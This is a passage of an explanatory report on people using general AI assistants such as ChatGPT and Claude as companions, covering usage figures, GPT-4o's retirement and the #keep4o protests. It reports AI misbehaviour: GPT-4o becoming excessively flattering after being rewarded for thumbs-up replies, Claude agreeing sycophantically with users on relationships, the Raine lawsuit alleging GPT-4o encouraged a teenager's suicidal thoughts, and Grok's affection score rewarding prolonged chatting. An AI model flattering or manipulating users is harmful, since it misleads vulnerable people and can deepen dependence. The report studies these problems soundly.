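Laestadius told Kokal that it would be hard to get ethical approval for experiments on people in crisis, and that the companies hold the data researchers need. Less vulnerable adults would be easier to study. A company could randomly assign consenting users to receive a notice, a break prompt, a limit they set themselves or none of these, and let outside researchers publish the results whatever they were. The researchers would need to ask about sleep and time with friends. They would also need to track use of other chatbots, because a fall in chat hours on the company's own product could mean that people had switched to another one.

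## General assistants used as companions

A user whose companion app ends the session can carry on talking in ChatGPT or Claude. Other people have never used a companion app but grew attached to an assistant they first opened for homework or emails.

### How many people confide in assistants

In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of US adults said they used AI chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they used them for companionship. That is roughly 27 million and 11 million people, though some of them were probably using companion apps.

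The companies' own figures look much smaller. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and a Harvard economist analysed 1.58 million ChatGPT messages. Only 1.9% of the messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. Anthropic found that people sought emotional support or personal advice in 2.9% of Claude conversations. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%, according to BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*.

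These figures are compatible, because Pew counted people while the companies counted messages or conversations. Suppose that 10% of users confide in ChatGPT, that a fifth of their messages are personal, and that everyone sends the same number of messages. The personal share of all messages would then be

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

or 2%, close to OpenAI's figure. At 2.5 billion messages a day, even 1.9% is 47.5 million. Counting by topic may also miss some attachment. When someone asks a chatbot they think of as their boyfriend for a pasta recipe, the message is still about cooking.

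Emotional use seems to have grown with GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on May 13, 2024. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracked posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% in January 2023 to 3.8% in April 2025, and posts about emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0% by November 2025. The statistical turning point for both came around GPT-4o's launch. Posts about romance remained rare, at 0.9%.

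### GPT-4o from flattery to retirement

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) calculated that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company explained that it had started rewarding the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, so this weakened the other training signals that had kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had said the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI's formal tests didn't measure sycophancy, and users in a trial seemed to like the update.

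That same month Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. In August his parents filed Raine v. OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan and discouraged him from talking to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. If so, this didn't prevent his death, but that doesn't settle whether the chatbot caused it. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides.

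On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the old model from most users' accounts without warning. At the launch event, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, the company restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

In September OpenAI introduced a router, software that passes sensitive or emotional messages to a different model, such as GPT-5, in the middle of a chat, whichever model the user has chosen. Users who chose the restored model therefore did not always get replies from it. The router is a sensible way to get a safer reply to someone in danger, but a person who has just confided something may then be answered in a different voice. Zo, by contrast, changed the subject when it detected a sensitive word.

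OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what percentage of users showed signs of serious trouble. The table applies those percentages to the 1.2 billion weekly users that DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reported in December 2026. The last column shows how much less often an updated GPT-5 gave undesirable replies than GPT-4o did in difficult conversations, as judged by clinicians.

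| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, if the share is unchanged | Reduction in undesirable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 42% |

These numbers are uncertain. Software that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would add 1.2 million people to a row. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI itself decided which replies were desirable.

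The report also weakens the safety argument for the August switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. OpenAI's automated tests rated 97% of the October model's replies as acceptable in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, but only 50% of replies from the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI published no such score for GPT-4o, so it is unclear how much safer the August model was.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on January 29, 2026, and removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, the day before Valentine's Day. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. By then the model had not been the default for six months, and only subscribers could choose it.

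### What the Keep4o protesters wanted

Users organised under the hashtag #keep4o, and three studies of their posts give rather different pictures.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) read 150 posts from the first 48 hours. About 78% of the Japanese posts expressed attachment, compared with 38% of the English posts, and the English posts included more jokes and insults. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. But the sample was small and nearly all from X, so the gap could also reflect who used the site and which posts the search found.

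*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment, and 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," to explain why a new model could not take over a companion's name and history.

Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model made people angrier. Posts that mentioned this loss were nearly twice as likely to mention users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief. Of the posts that used words like "forced", 52% mentioned rights, though there were only 31 such posts. The full sample of 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts.

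Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to sort them by topic, reason and demand. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. Of those that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, 21% objected to changes such as the router, and about 1% wanted compensation or similar redress. The sorting may contain many errors because Wu has so far checked only the reasons, using one human reader and a sample of 200 posts.

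People who were glad to see the model go are unlikely to have used a protest hashtag, so this does not show what ChatGPT's users in general thought. It does show that the protest was about more than heartbreak. OpenAI could have met some of the demands without keeping GPT-4o, by giving longer notice and saying plainly when another model was answering, but that would not have satisfied Rui's partner.

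One member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote, "I hope it dies soon." Concern about the model's alignment is a reasonable safety argument, but the wording was insensitive to the many readers who thought of the model as a friend.

### Whether the newer models lost their empathy

Protesters often said that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to a chatbot. They ran each script five times on three OpenAI models and used software to score each of the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

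| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at noticing danger but more willing to give advice that the researchers thought should come from a professional. The researchers were most concerned about a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But in the script about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored two points lower than GPT-4o for safe advice.

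Keeman and Keeman suggest that users missed GPT-4o because it was erratic. It may have produced a few strikingly perceptive replies that people remembered and failures they didn't notice. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and nobody campaigned to keep it. The researchers respond that few people chatted with o4-mini, which may be true but makes the theory hard to test.

The study doesn't show that the protesters imagined the change. Keeman's company makes the scoring software, and no clinicians checked its scores. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which leaves little room to distinguish a good reply from an excellent one. The researchers also tested the models outside ChatGPT, with no memories of the user, and used a small version of GPT-5. A model can acknowledge someone's feelings as well as its predecessor did but lack the jokes, pet names and rhythm that made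 the earlier model recognisable. Replika users missed this sort of behaviour when the chatbot changed in 2023.

The trade-off between noticing a crisis and holding back advice is the more useful result, because a company that tested only for missed crises would have seen only an improvement.

### How other companies handle attachment

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. The companies included OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

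Meta offers a general assistant and a set of AI characters in the same apps. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the relevant passages and later blocked teenagers from the characters.

Elon Musk's xAI added companions to its assistant, Grok, in July 2025. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious anime character with an affection score that rises as the user chats. The score gives people a reason to keep talking whether or not the conversation is doing them good. Being an assistant doesn't by itself make a chatbot safe. In Liao, Lim and colleagues' simulated crises, Grok 4.3 did about as badly as Replika.

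OpenAI considered moving in the same direction. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but the company postponed the change. In January 2026 it began using software to predict which users were under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the hours when it was active. Adults the software mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie. Allowing erotica would make it more likely that some adults become romantically attached to ChatGPT. If OpenAI then had to withdraw the feature, it would face the same problem Luka did when it removed erotic roleplay from Replika.

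OpenAI's stated policy is to discourage exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Such attachment is close to what other researchers call dependence. The policy still allows for a widower who likes to chat in the evening. In its example of a good reply, the model thanks a user who prefers talking to AI over real people and adds, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them."

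Anthropic has concentrated on sycophancy. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used software to identify about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. The software classified 9% of them as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. For example, Claude might agree that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only one side. Claude was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user argued back (18% against 9%).

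### Rules or judgment

To limit emotional reliance, a company might set a rule that the assistant should encourage users to see people whenever they say they prefer talking to it. This would suit a student who has stopped seeing her friends, but it would annoy a nurse who says it as a joke after a 12-hour shift on a crowded ward. The company could keep adding exceptions for cases like hers, or it could train the model to understand the rule's purpose and judge each case itself.

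OpenAI is moving towards relying more on its models' judgment. On October 29, 2026, it updated its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is based on five values, including human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves, and care, which includes attention to their circumstances. A new passage covers how a model should use memories and other context to work out what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

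The document describes an aim, and OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully follow it, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reported. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds it much like the previous version and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in a hard case. The nurse and the student are a hard case because they might type the same words.

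The best evidence that teaching models reasons is effective comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), for which Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although those situations were quite different from the ones in the test. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

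Anthropic's work on relationship advice suggests the same thing. The company wrote imaginary scenarios in which users pushed back, had Claude answer each one twice, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against those principles. It then tested newer models by giving them the first part of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on subjects the scenarios didn't cover. But Anthropic had changed many other things between the two models, so it can't say how much the scenarios contributed.

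Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could therefore learn to handle loneliness well in the kinds of conversation its trainers imagined, but still go back to flattery in a long role-play.

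Training can also generalise in unintended ways, so broad generalisation is an advantage only if the company has trained the right behaviour. Rewarding GPT-4o for replies that users liked made it flatter them, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, training models to sound warm made them endorse more false beliefs.

On this evidence, judgment is better than fixed rules for handling emotional reliance, because so much depends on context, though none of these experiments followed people who were attached to an assistant. Fixed rules still suit the few cases that are easy to recognise and where mistakes are serious, such as giving a correct crisis number or refusing sexual role-play with a known minor. Rules are also easier to check, since an outsider can test in an afternoon whether a chatbot gives the right number but can't assess its judgment that quickly.

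### What assistants and companions share

General assistants and companion chatbots both remember facts about the user, and a company can change either overnight. Do and colleagues compared disruptions across platforms and showed how much distress such changes can cause.

General assistants are harder to adjust for companionship because people also use them for tasks. The same model may comfort a widower and draft contracts, so a change in tone meant for one use can affect the other. Task use also makes routing harder, since a novelist writing about a suicidal character may trigger the router.

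General assistants and companion apps also have different financial incentives, though the difference has narrowed. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, many of them for help with work, and OpenAI doesn't need them to become emotionally attached to the chatbot. But OpenAI now also sells advertising, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that people are using the consumer version more for personal tasks and less for work. If advertising becomes a large part of its income, OpenAI will have more reason to value long, intimate conversations.

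The biggest practical difference between general assistants and companion apps is who uses them. Suppose software catches 90% of dependent users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On a companion app where 5% of users are dependent, about 83% of the people it flags would be dependent. If the share among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is 0.15%, the software would correctly flag 1.62 million people and wrongly flag about 12 million, so only about 12% of its flags would be right. A measure that is tolerable on Replika, such as a compulsory break, could therefore fall mostly on people who aren't dependent if OpenAI copied it.

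### Why companion research might not apply

A sceptic could go further and argue that the companion record is a poor guide to assistants. People who install Replika or Character.AI are looking for a relationship, and the apps give them characters designed to provide one. Much of the recorded harm came from such characters, including the possessive goodbyes and the therapist characters that made false promises. In simulated crises, assistants referred users to help far more reliably than companions did. A company that made its assistant colder in response to what happened on Replika would be addressing a problem most of its users don't have, and would take some comfort away from the tenth of American adults who use chatbots for emotional support.

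Worse, the comparison could direct attention to the wrong danger. Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggested that assistants can displace human contact even when people use them for practical tasks. If assistants isolate people mainly in this way, guardrails against love and longing will not prevent that isolation.

This is a good argument against copying companion apps' guardrails wholesale, and against assuming that the apps' rates of harm apply to ChatGPT. It is weaker for the minority who already treat an assistant as a companion. Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT even though OpenAI offered it for general use and he had not gone looking for a relationship. New York's new law for minors covers assistants as well as companion apps, which makes sense for users like him.

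The argument also overlooks that much of the evidence came from general models. The best experiments on warmth, attachment and sycophancy, by Fang, Kirk, Ibrahim and their respective colleagues, used these models, so it is applying their findings to Replika that is doubtful.
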